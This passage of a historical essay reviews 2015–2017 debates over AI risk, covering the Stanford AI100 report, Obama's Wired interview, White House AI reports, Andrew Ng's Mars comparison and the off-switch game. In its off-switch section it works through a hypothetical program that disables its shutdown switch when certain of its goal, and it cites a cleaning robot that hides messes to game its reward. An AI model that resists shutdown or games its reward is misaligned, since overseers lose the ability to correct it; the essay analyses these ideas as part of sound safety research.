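The standing committee, whose seven members included Horvitz, expected to have several years to prepare. Within months, AI was attracting so much public interest that the committee shortened its schedule, Grosz and Stone (2018) recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, chaired the committee, and Peter Stone, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel.

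The panel's members came from universities, companies and a nonprofit laboratory, and a few were scholars of law, economics and policy. Some were already part of the dispute. Rodney Brooks had helped Atkinson with his report, and Oren Etzioni was a critic of the warnings. Erik Brynjolfsson was one of the two economists whose fears about jobs Atkinson had called a myth. No member came from Bostrom's institute, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute.

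The members brainstormed online, spent a full day in February 2016 writing several sections together, and revised them over the following months. At a last meeting in July they chose the main messages, which appear in the margins of the report. They thanked Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", so the drafting probably involved some disagreement.

### One city, fifteen years

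The standing committee, which set the panel's task, considered a survey of the whole field or a study of one technology or area of application. It chose "AI and Life in 2030" because the different uses of AI would affect one another. It focused on cities because most people live in them, and on a typical North American city because the panel had no time to deal with the variety of cities around the world. The panel picked eight domains: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. In each, it looked back about fifteen years and forward about fifteen.

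The focus on city life also excluded military uses of AI. According to the preface, this was not meant to minimise the need to monitor AI in warfare, including potentially destabilising developments. But it left out autonomous weapons, one of the most disputed subjects of the previous year, when ITIF and Dvorsky had argued over them.

The charge, as Grosz and Stone describe it, asked the panel for likely advances over fifteen years, their influence on daily life in cities, and the technical and policy work they would require. It did not ask about loss of control, which had been on Horvitz's list. This was a reasonable first assignment for a project meant to last a century, but it meant the panel could report on the danger only through 2030, while most of the people giving warnings were talking about longer periods. A researcher in 2016 who put the chance of superintelligence at 5 percent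 by 2030 and 50 percent by 2100 could agree that it was unlikely by 2030. If she also thought that learning to control it could take fifty years, she would still want the work to start at once.

### Not imminent, not by 2030, not possible

In the executive summary, the panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to do so in the near future. In the overview, it went further, writing that, unlike in the movies, there was no race of superhuman robots "on the horizon or probably even possible".

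These passages make three claims of very different strength: that AI was not about to threaten humanity in 2016, that it would not do so by 2030, and that superhuman machines could probably never exist. The panel had good evidence for the first claim, some evidence about the second and almost none about the third.

The panel supported its claim that AI was no imminent threat by pointing out that every existing system was narrow. Each application needed years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction", so progress in one domain did not carry over to the next. The most impressive recent success was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had just beaten a human champion at the board game Go. It had learned from records of expert games and then improved by playing against itself, but it could play only Go. Few of those warning about AI would have disagreed with the panel on this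 point. Bostrom and Soares, for example, were not claiming that the machines of 2016 were about to take over. The panel also limited its reassurance to machines that might "autonomously choose" to harm people, and acknowledged that people could use AI to do harm.

Looking for long-term goals was sensible, because the argument about shutdown applies only to systems that pursue some result over time, and a program that labels photographs does not. This was a better test than asking whether machines were conscious or hated people. But "self-sustaining" and "intent" made the test narrower than the argument requires. If a delivery company gave its driving program a goal for the whole year, the program would have the same reason to avoid shutdown whether or not it had anything like intentions of its own.

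The panel implied the claim about 2030 without quite stating it. It wrote of "the near future" and, in the next sentence, of useful applications likely to emerge by 2030, so a reader would naturally connect the two. It supported the claim with a survey of current research. It expected more systems designed to work with people, and a return of older methods as researchers discovered the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone. In the policy chapter, it predicted that advances would come gradually, without "sudden, unexpected jumps" in technique.

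The report also contained evidence for being less sure. In 2004, no team finished the Pentagon research agency's desert race for driverless vehicles. The panel wrote that few people in 2000 had predicted that companies would be putting self-driving and partly self-driving cars on city streets by 2015. It also called the rate of progress in AI "patchy and unpredictable" and noted that small improvements can occasionally make entirely new applications possible. This implied that experts could be badly surprised within fifteen years, though not that general AI was close, since self-driving cars are narrow AI. The summary and overview do not put a probability on such a surprise.

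The remark that superhuman robots were probably not possible had the least support. The overview gives no argument for it before turning to the benefits of AI. The panel's own definition of intelligence also counts against it. A few pages later, the panel placed calculators, thermostats, animals and people on a single spectrum, and wrote that the difference between a calculator and a human brain was "not one of kind, but of scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality". This view gave "no special status to the human brain", and the panel added that some systems, such as those that schedule flights at an airport, already exceeded people at least in speed. If the difference is one of degree, anyone who thinks machines must stop at or below the human level needs to explain what would stop them.

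The remark could charitably be read as being only about films. The panel wrote of a "race" of "robots", and it expected little of robots soon because reliable mechanical parts are expensive, which would limit them to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future. But a superintelligence could be software running in a data centre, and the price of mechanical arms would not delay it. In 2014 Horvitz had asked whether a loss of control was possible and had hoped for studies that might show it to be infeasible, but the overview gave half a sentence to a related question.

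Like many of those who rebutted the warnings in 2015, the panel mainly responded to the danger as films portrayed it. In the summary and overview, it contrasted its findings with films, novels and "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press", and did not mention Bostrom's or Russell's arguments. Its finding therefore sounded like a judgment on the warnings in general, though the panel had not addressed the ones that were hardest to answer.

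### Fear as a cost to safety

The panel also argued that alarm about AI could do harm. It wrote that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", missteps would slow the technology or drive it "underground", impeding work on making AI safe and reliable. In the policy chapter, it added that misunderstandings of AI, "especially against a background of scare-mongering", could feed opposition to technologies that might benefit everyone.

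The panel's argument is more interesting than Atkinson's. He complained that alarm would reduce research funding and economic growth, but someone who feared extinction could answer that preventing it was worth some lost growth. The panel argued that fear would damage safety. If that is right, even people who care only about preventing a catastrophe should want less alarm.

The panel's argument holds only if warnings produce fear, the fear produces bad policy, the policy slows AI or pushes it out of sight, and safety work suffers as a result. The last step depends on whether safety work slows down along with AI. Suppose general AI is thirty years away and learning to control it will take forty years of work. If nothing changes, it arrives with ten years of that work left to do. If fear delays its arrival by ten years and safety work continues at full speed, the work is finished in time. But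 if fear also halves the pace of safety work, only twenty years' worth is done when general AI arrives, and people are worse off than if nobody had been afraid. The panel assumed something like this last case. It may have been thinking that engineers learn to make systems reliable by building and testing them, but it did not say so.

Driving AI "underground" is more plainly harmful, because outsiders cannot inspect hidden work. Yet the panel stated without qualification that these missteps "will result", and it gave no example of a technology that fear had driven into hiding. In 2015 public alarm had, if anything, helped safety work, since Musk had donated to it. One donation is weak evidence about the long run, but the summary offered no evidence that alarm harms safety work.

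The nearest thing to evidence was a study of privacy law in five countries by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, which the panel cited in the policy chapter. Mulligan sat on AI100's standing committee. Spain and France had strict and detailed rules, and companies there concentrated on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany combined vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there hired privacy specialists and took more responsibility. The study is a good reason to prefer one style of regulation over another, but it is not about public fear, and the approach it favours still includes enforcement.

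The panel made three general recommendations:

1. Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI. Officials without it might forbid a useful application, or approve a dangerous one on the word of the company selling it.
2. Governments should remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. Two American laws, on computer fraud and on copyright, left it unclear whether academics and journalists could take apart a company's system to examine it.
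3. Public and private funders should pay for more research, across several disciplines, on how AI affects society. The panel thought that society was "underinvesting" in this.

The panel also thought that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one domain to another. It preferred to let existing agencies handle the uses of AI in their own sectors, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. This approach suits narrow AI well, but it would fit general AI poorly because general AI would belong to every sector at once. The panel itself saw a growing gap between regulation by sector and the questions that AI raises across all sectors.

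ITIF would have liked the panel's warning that badly informed regulation "would be a tragic mistake", but the panel treated several concerns that Atkinson called myths as real problems. It noted that some speech recognition worked poorly for women and for people with accents, that AI could make inequality worse, and that predictive policing might lead to unjustified monitoring of innocent people. It expected AI to replace tasks more often than whole occupations in the near term, but wrote that it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the wealth AI would create. The panel made the wrong-priority argument mostly by devoting its pages and recommendations to nearer problems. Although it wanted research on safety, none of its three recommendations was about keeping control of very capable systems.

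### How a limited finding became reassurance

The report got a lot of coverage for an academic study. Grosz and Stone listed coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Christian Science Monitor*, NPR, the BBC and CBC radio. They also credited the report with helping to shape White House workshops and reports on AI. According to GeekWire, though, officials were already reviewing the results of that year's workshops by the day the report appeared.

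GeekWire was fairly careful. It told readers to put away their *Terminator* nightmares "at least for the next 15 years" and reported the warnings about jobs. It also contrasted the panel with Hawking and Musk, who had worried that AI could get out of hand, and wrote that the panel saw no cause for "immediate" concern. The panel had looked only fifteen years ahead and Hawking had given no date, but readers could easily conclude that the experts had examined his argument and rejected it.

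In November, Digital Trends dropped more of the panel's qualifications. Its headline, *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*, turned the absence of an imminent threat into a prediction about how robots would behave. The article opened by telling readers they could "take a breath" and forget about robot attacks, at least anytime soon. It took the panel's key sentence from *Fast Company*, and the wording inside the quotation marks had changed slightly. It also quoted Stone, who said people worried that robots would suddenly and "spontaneously" do things nobody wanted. He was "highly optimistic" about AI on balance, though he said people could use any technology in evil ways.

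Journalists were not the only ones to single out the passage about the imminent threat. Wladawsky-Berger (2016), a commentary by a former IBM executive, described it as the report's key finding, although the panel's task had been to study daily life in a city. In December, Horvitz showed a slide headed "Rise of the Machines" that contained only two sentences from the executive summary, on the imminent threat and on long-term goals. An earlier slide in the same talk mentioned that the experts of 2009 had disagreed about superintelligence. The sentence about the imminent threat was always likely to be quoted without the rest of the report, because it was short, came from Stanford and answered the question most people were asking.

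The panel is also partly responsible for how people read its report. A reporter could have quoted the overview accurately to support the claim that scientists had dismissed superhuman machines altogether.

### The critics and the panel's own account

Most of the published criticism came from people who did not particularly fear superintelligence. HuffPost's *Being Human in the Age of Intelligent Machines* said there was perhaps no better source on current AI than the report. But it took the main message to be "don't be afraid!" and complained that this reassurance appeared on every page.

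HuffPost first objected that "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030" constantly referred to "society" although the standing committee had no social scientist who could analyse it. In HuffPost's view, the report was written for officials and judges and had little to say about what happens to families when unskilled workers are no longer needed. HuffPost also found it embarrassing to suggest that the poorest people in the world would benefit from online courses, since someone who lives on a dollar a day is unlikely to own a tablet. Some of this criticism was unfair. The panel, unlike the committee, included an economist who had written about these workers, and it had argued that everyone should be entitled to a share of the wealth that AI produces. HuffPost's other objection was that the panel had missed a philosophical question. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers had defined human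 beings by their ability to think, which they denied to machines, and HuffPost thought the panel should have asked how thinking machines affect that definition.

Grosz and Stone accepted part of the complaint about membership. They wrote that the short schedule had left the panel less diverse in geography and discipline than they wanted, and that the committee had since added people from the social sciences and humanities. AI100's next panel also criticized the 2016 report, writing in *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) that several of its passages could be read as "techno-solutionism". Gillian Hadfield, a member of the later panel, said that the first report had treated risks "only briefly", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises*.

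Grosz and Stone also explained that the panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered far too hopeful or far too gloomy, although the popular press printed plenty of both. The panel wanted the report to be a sober assessment by people who worked on AI. It had concentrated on specialized AI because general AI was much further off, and in 2018 Grosz and Stone still called a general-purpose capability "science fiction". Like Brooks, they thought that people misjudge machines by generalising from one intelligent act to others. For example, driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, so an AI that can do the first can't necessarily do the second.

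There is a good case for this approach. A panel of seventeen needs some common ground, and a public guide to AI in 2030 would be worse if it spent half its length on scenarios that few panelists thought likely. The popular press had also printed a lot of nonsense about killer robots, and the report treated utopian predictions the same way as frightening ones.

The decision to leave out both extremes affects how much the report's finding about the threat is worth. If the panel gave little weight to pessimistic positions from the beginning, its finding of no cause for concern mainly reflects what its members already believed. Leaving out both extremes is also not neutral when the question is about a rare disaster. If nine of ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at zero and one puts it at 10 percent, their average is 1 percent, which is a large risk of human extinction. If the organisers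 set aside the tenth expert as too pessimistic, the average becomes zero. The tenth expert may well be wrong, but somebody has to examine the argument to find out.

Grosz and Stone quoted the philosopher James Moor, who held that people in ethical arguments mostly agree on values and disagree about the facts. That describes the dispute over superintelligence fairly well, since both sides wanted safe AI and disagreed about timing and control. AI100 aimed to bring expert knowledge to such factual questions. Horvitz had put the question of control on his list in 2014, but the first panel's charge did not include it.

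## Obama's Wired interview and the White House reports of 2016

President Barack Obama gave his view of the warnings in an interview that *Wired* published on 12 October 2016. On the same day, his science advisers signed a White House report on AI, which came out with a plan for federal research. Obama's officials thought general AI was decades away, as did the Stanford panel, whose work they cited. They were more careful than ITIF in deciding what a government should do about a danger that might be real but seemed distant.

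### The interview

Obama guest-edited *Wired*'s November issue and chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI. According to MIT News, they met at the White House, and the magazine's editor-in-chief, Scott Dadich, moderated. Dadich asked about the fear, which he associated with Musk and Bostrom, that AI would outpace people's ability to understand it.

Obama answered that specialized AI was "the more immediate concern". If a computer could play Go, he said, an algorithm that maximized profits on the New York Stock Exchange was probably within sight, and whoever developed it first could bring down the market. Someone could also direct an algorithm to find the nuclear codes and launch missiles. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, which reprinted the exchange, he had told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over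 the world." He wanted them to worry about hostile governments and other groups that might use such algorithms to break into American systems. He saw this as the same kind of work as existing cybersecurity, but against better-equipped attackers.

Obama's missile example is closer to Bostrom's argument than it first appears. He described a very effective algorithm that teaches itself and has only one job. A driving program that optimizes only for speed is dangerous for similar reasons. But Obama attributed the danger to the attacker who assigns the job. In the careful version of the warning, a well-meaning owner may still give the system a faulty goal, and keeping attackers out does not prevent that.

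Ito generally agreed with Obama but said a few people saw a fairly high chance of generalized AI within ten years. He thought it would first take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", which people could watch for, though he did not name any. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and "yank that electricity out of the wall" just before generalized AI arrived.

Obama sounds dismissive in the joke but not in the rest of the interview. In another passage, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quoted, he saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was on the horizon. He said it might be three or five decades away, or might never arrive, and he expected that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. He also qualified his instruction to the security team with the words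 "as much" and "yet". He ranked the concern below cybersecurity and postponed it, but he did not call it foolish, which ITIF had come close to doing.

Postponing concern about general AI was reasonable only if the time between the first clear benchmark and general AI was longer than the time people needed to learn how to control it. Obama estimated neither. His suggestion of keeping someone near the power cord would also work only if every laboratory in the world followed it. When Dadich asked about an arms race, Obama said that international norms for AI were in their infancy and that Russia, China and Iran did not always share American values. He wanted to tell other countries, "We're willing to restrain ourselves if you are willing to restrain yourselves."

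### The power cord and the off-switch game

Others had seriously proposed cutting the power. In a 1951 radio lecture, the computing pioneer Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A month after Obama's interview, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quoted Turing and cited comments at ITIF's 2015 debate for the same idea. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers, had spoken at that debate.

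Their reply begins with Omohundro's argument that most goals give a machine a reason to stay on. Russell's short version was that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The researchers wrote that switching off an advanced system might be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go, and asked whether designers could build a machine that has a reason not to disable its off switch.

In their game a robot moves first and a person may respond. Suppose the robot is the delivery company's driving program and it has found a new route. It has three choices:

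1. It can take the route without asking. This stands for disabling the switch or getting round the owner in some other way.
2. It can propose the route and wait, and the owner then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The program tries to do what is good for the owner but is unsure what that is. The owner can recognise a good route when she sees one, but she could never have written down everything she cares about in advance.

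Suppose the route is worth +10 to her if it is good and −10 if it is bad, perhaps because it runs past a school at closing time. The program estimates a 60 percent chance that it is good. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, the owner approves a good route and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is better by 4, the expected loss that her veto removes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. Here, the owner's decision to approve or stop the route is information about whether it is good.

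If the owner never makes a mistake, a program that is certain the route is good expects 10 whether it acts or waits, so it gains nothing from the switch. If she wrongly stops one good route in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the program does better by disabling the switch. The table gives the expected values for three levels of confidence. In the last column, the owner makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the route is good or bad.

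| Program's confidence that the route is good | Acts without asking | Waits, owner never errs | Waits, owner errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the program gains by waiting whenever the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 60 percent sure, it will defer to an owner who errs less than 40 percent of the time, but if it is 95 percent sure, the owner must err less than 5 percent of the time. If it is 100 percent sure, it never gains by deferring.

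The program's certainty could do harm if the program were wrong. If its designers left pedestrians out of its score, for example, it could be certain that a route is worth 10 when it is really worth −10. It would then treat the owner's attempt to stop it as her mistake, and she would lose the use of the switch when she needed it.

As well as having doubts, the program must believe that the owner presses the switch because of what she wants. If it thinks she presses it for reasons unrelated to the route, it learns nothing from her decision and has no reason to wait. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown. At best, they got a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

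Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not want every machine to defer to everyone. They argued that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch, because the car has better information than the toddler about what it should do. In their simulations, a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. A company that sells such machines would therefore have a commercial reason to make them less uncertain.

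The game is also very simple, since the robot makes one decision and can learn what the person wants only from her choice. The researchers acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed a different simplification by working out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, but it was still a theoretical analysis.

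The result partly supports people who thought machines would stay under control, since it describes a machine that has its own reason to accept shutdown, but somebody has to design the machine that way. Obama's joke about pulling the plug was also partly sensible, because he spoke of doing it when general AI was *about* to happen, and a machine that isn't yet very capable cannot do much to stop anyone. But his plan again depends on people noticing in time.

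### What the White House wrote about general AI

The White House worked on AI through the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Between 24 May and 7 July 2016, White House officials co-hosted five public workshops in Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C., and more than 2,000 people attended. The Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers, especially at the Seattle workshop on law and governance, put short-term concerns ahead of general AI. The Pittsburgh workshop dealt with safety and control.

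The government also received 161 written replies to a request for comments, and MIRI published excerpts. An official of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of "rogue AI" rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, which is how films portray the danger. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, but that research to make AI safer was urgent and that safety engineering for AI should become a discipline of its own.

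In their covering letter to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council wrote that a "broad chasm" separated narrow AI from general AI, and that decades of attempts to bridge it had made little progress. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

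The council's own evidence was less settled than the letter. One of its footnotes gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. The council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's view that it was very unlikely within twenty years, or by 2036. Another footnote mentioned a review of technology forecasts that found predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The council also noted that the recent pace of improvement had surprised experts. On a well-known image recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent.

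The council also described the fear of an intelligence explosion and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best preparation was to deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It added that prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but that this should not be the main driver of AI policy.

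This is a better argument than Atkinson's because it does not depend on superintelligence being impossible or a century away. An official who thought the danger real and one who thought it absurd could both vote for safer software. The weakness is in the word "almost", because the two officials would agree on testing self-driving cars but would probably disagree about how much to spend on controlling machines that nobody could yet build. The council's passage did not give an amount.

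The council had good reason to think that work on present systems would help with later ones. It reprinted five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken in Pittsburgh. The paper describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster, or covers up a mess because its reward depends on seeing no messes. The delivery van makes the same kind of mistake. In its reply to the White House, the Future of Humanity Institute had proposed four topics on which research could begin. The five problems include two of these topics, reward hacking and the oversight of systems that people cannot constantly check. They do not include a third, interruptibility, which concerns machines that have an incentive to resist human interference. Engineers were unlikely to learn much about that from the cleaning robots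 of 2016.

The workshops also produced different ideas about how to find faults. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, recommended listing many possible bad outcomes and testing for each one. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote in his reply that researchers needed the "security mindset" of people who try to break into their own systems, and that trial and error would be the wrong way to develop superintelligent machines. Moore's method works for failures that somebody has thought of. The council gave the example of a photo-captioning program that was accurate on most photos but labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla", a failure that testing had missed.

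The council wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. Atkinson had predicted that people would never build such systems. Somebody would have to enforce the council's rule, though the council reported that commenters generally opposed broad regulation of AI research or practice.

The council also took up Obama's idea of benchmarks. It recommended that its subcommittee on AI watch for milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government monitor progress in other countries, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach a milestone. Researchers had suggested three kinds of sign to watch for: a single system that handles broad, loosely structured tasks, such as all of the housework; a single method that replaces several; and progress on a specific problem, such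 as transferring what a program has learned to new tasks. The council noted that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make progress harder to track.

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which the council issued with the report, called the lack of methods for ensuring that AI is safe and predictable a "critical gap". It made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies and described research on their security and control as critically important. But it also listed general-purpose AI among the goals that deserved long-term federal investment. The government, which already spent about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research, was proposing to help develop general AI while advising that worries about it should have little effect on policy. These positions are compatible if research on control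 keeps up with research on capability, but Soares had said that it was not keeping up.

MIRI, whose staff were among the people most worried about superintelligence, called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate and recommended research on long-term risks. Nine months earlier, ITIF had given people with such worries a mock prize.

### Jobs, and the next administration

The White House gave much more attention to jobs. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, spoke at the New York workshop on 7 July. In his speech, *Is This Time Different?* (Furman 2016), he said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of AI", a view close to Atkinson's. Productivity growth had slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies, and in the United States it had fallen from 2.3 percent a year in the decade to 2004 to 1.1 percent in the decade after.

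Atkinson expected the number of jobs to hold up, as it had after earlier inventions. Furman largely agreed but did not find the precedent comforting. He worried that "this time could be the same", because people might keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay. Full-time workers with only a high school degree earned more than 80 percent as much as those with a college degree in 1975, but less than 60 percent as much by 2014. Estimates of the share of American jobs at risk from automation ranged from 9 percent to about half. Furman set that dispute aside and used the higher estimate to compare jobs by pay. By that estimate, automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs that paid less than $20 an hour and only 4 percent of those that paid more than $40.

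He was also unsure that everyone would find new work. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one had fallen from 98 percent in the 1950s to 88 percent, and had recently been falling by nearly 0.2 percentage points a year. Another 25 years at that rate would bring it to about 83 percent, even without a sudden wave of robots. He opposed replacing existing welfare programmes with a universal basic income, because spreading the same money over everyone would leave less for the poor. For example, $10,000 divided between the two poorest people in a group of ten gives them $5,000 each, but divided equally among all ten it gives them only $1,000 each. He preferred training, help with finding jobs, more progressive taxes and a higher minimum wage. The White House returned to the subject in December with *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016),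 the follow-up on jobs that the council had recommended.

Furman's speech shows why the wrong-priority argument appealed to officials. He could measure wages and employment and name laws that might improve them, and nobody could do the same for superintelligence. But being easier to measure did not necessarily make wages and employment the larger problem.

At an event on 24 March 2017, Donald Trump's Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said AI taking American jobs was so far away that it was "not even on my radar screen", Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017) reported. When the interviewer, Mike Allen, suggested seven years, Mnuchin answered "50 or 100 more years", according to GeekWire's transcript. He did not count self-driving cars as AI because they used "real technology we have today", Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017) reported.

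Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, compared Mnuchin's remarks to denying climate change. Fortune's *CEO Daily* (2017) defended Mnuchin after its writer watched the video and concluded that he had meant human-like general intelligence, which many experts did put 50 or more years away. This is a plausible explanation of his timeline, but it doesn't justify his remark about jobs, because Furman was concerned with narrow systems such as the self-service checkouts already replacing cashiers. Obama's officials had separated narrow AI from general AI so that they could act on the first while they waited for the second. Mnuchin used "AI" to mean only general AI, so he saw nothing to act on.

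## Andrew Ng's Mars comparison and Oren Etzioni's poll of AI researchers

Well before Mnuchin's remarks, two heads of AI laboratories had argued that dangerous AI was too far off to worry about. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, used a comparison to Mars, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and sat on the Stanford panel, used a poll of AI researchers. Both had more authority on the subject than a Treasury Secretary or a think tank because they knew from their own work what AI systems could and could not do.

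### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before joining Baidu, made the comparison in an interview with the news site Fusion in late February 2015. The text is in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and Siegel (2015) linked to it under the same headline on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February. Ng said he had no more reason to work on the danger of evil AI than on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars." He explained that people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there hundreds of years from now, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now."

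Andrew Ng repeated his Mars comparison for at least two years. On 9 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo won at Go, he told the Structure Data conference in San Francisco that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

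In the 2015 version Ng was explaining why he did not do this work himself. In the later versions he seems to be telling everyone else not to worry either, though his actual position was milder. In San Francisco he said he didn't object if people started committees to study the danger, "but I don't want to be on it." At NIPS, a large machine learning conference, in December 2015, he used overpopulation on Alpha Centauri as the comparison instead. Krakovna (2015) reports in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that he also said there that someone should be doing long-term safety research, even if it did not appeal to him. He presumably did not think anyone should be working on overpopulation on Mars, so the comparison does not fully match his view.

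### Why Ng thought it was too early

Ng's main reason was technical. He told Fusion he saw no path for the software his colleagues wrote to "turn evil", and that most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentience. Almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from many examples with the right answers attached, such as labelled photographs. The supply of labelled examples limits what such a program can learn. He said translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

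This is good evidence about the programs of 2015, but the words "evil" and "sentience" describe the danger as films portray it. A van that speeds past a school is dangerous without being evil or sentient. Ng was also less sure about the future than his comparison implies. He wrote on Quora that his group and others were excited about learning methods that don't need labels, that they all hoped for a breakthrough, and that "none of us can predict when there will be one."

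At NIPS, Ng argued that long-range forecasts were useless because even superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, could not predict anything five years ahead. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, answered that if nobody knows anything past five years, nobody can rule out general AI in twenty. Shanahan was right, and his objection also applies to Ng's own forecast that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Yann LeCun of Facebook compared the route to general AI to travelling through mountains in fog, with some peaks visible and an unknown number hidden.

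Ng also thought the fear distracted people from job losses. In a San Francisco talk, he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income or, since America might not be ready for that, paying people to study. On Quora he claimed that fears of killer AI were already causing policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". A year after the San Francisco talk, he went further and said that hype about evil AI served to "whitewash" the loss of jobs, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

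Ng did not name any policymaker or identify any misallocated money. The White House, at least, had put jobs ahead of superintelligence. Musk's $10 million for safety research was less than 1 percent of what the American government spent on unclassified AI research in a year. Ng may have been right that newspapers gave killer robots too much space, but his claim was about resources, and the known spending on safety was small.

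### Russell's answer

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell made two points in reply to the comparison. The first was that when to start worrying about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take.

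Russell's second point was that Ng's comparison didn't fit AI. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were spending heavily to make AI more capable. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

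The asteroid is an imperfect example, since astronomers would know its date and path, and Ng's complaint was that nobody knew either for AI. A stronger objection is that Ng's comparison implies a very long warning. A Martian colony of 1,000 people that grew by 2 percent a year would need about 700 years to reach a billion, and anyone could watch it happen. Bostrom and others feared that AI might go from harmless to uncontrollable much faster, perhaps with no stage at which the problem was both obvious and still easy to fix. Nobody knew whether they were right, but Ng's comparison works only if they were wrong.

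Before Ng spoke, people who worried about superintelligence had already argued that preparing for it could take a long time. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) called for more research at once, even though its two writers expected human-level AI later than AI scientists generally did. They thought a good outcome would probably need several decades of research and coordination.

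### How long the work takes, and the chance of an early arrival

To see the effect of lead time, suppose that a researcher in 2016 thinks general AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2026, 5 percent by 2036, 15 percent by 2046, 30 percent by 2056 and 50 percent by 2066. She also thinks that learning to control it will take thirty years.

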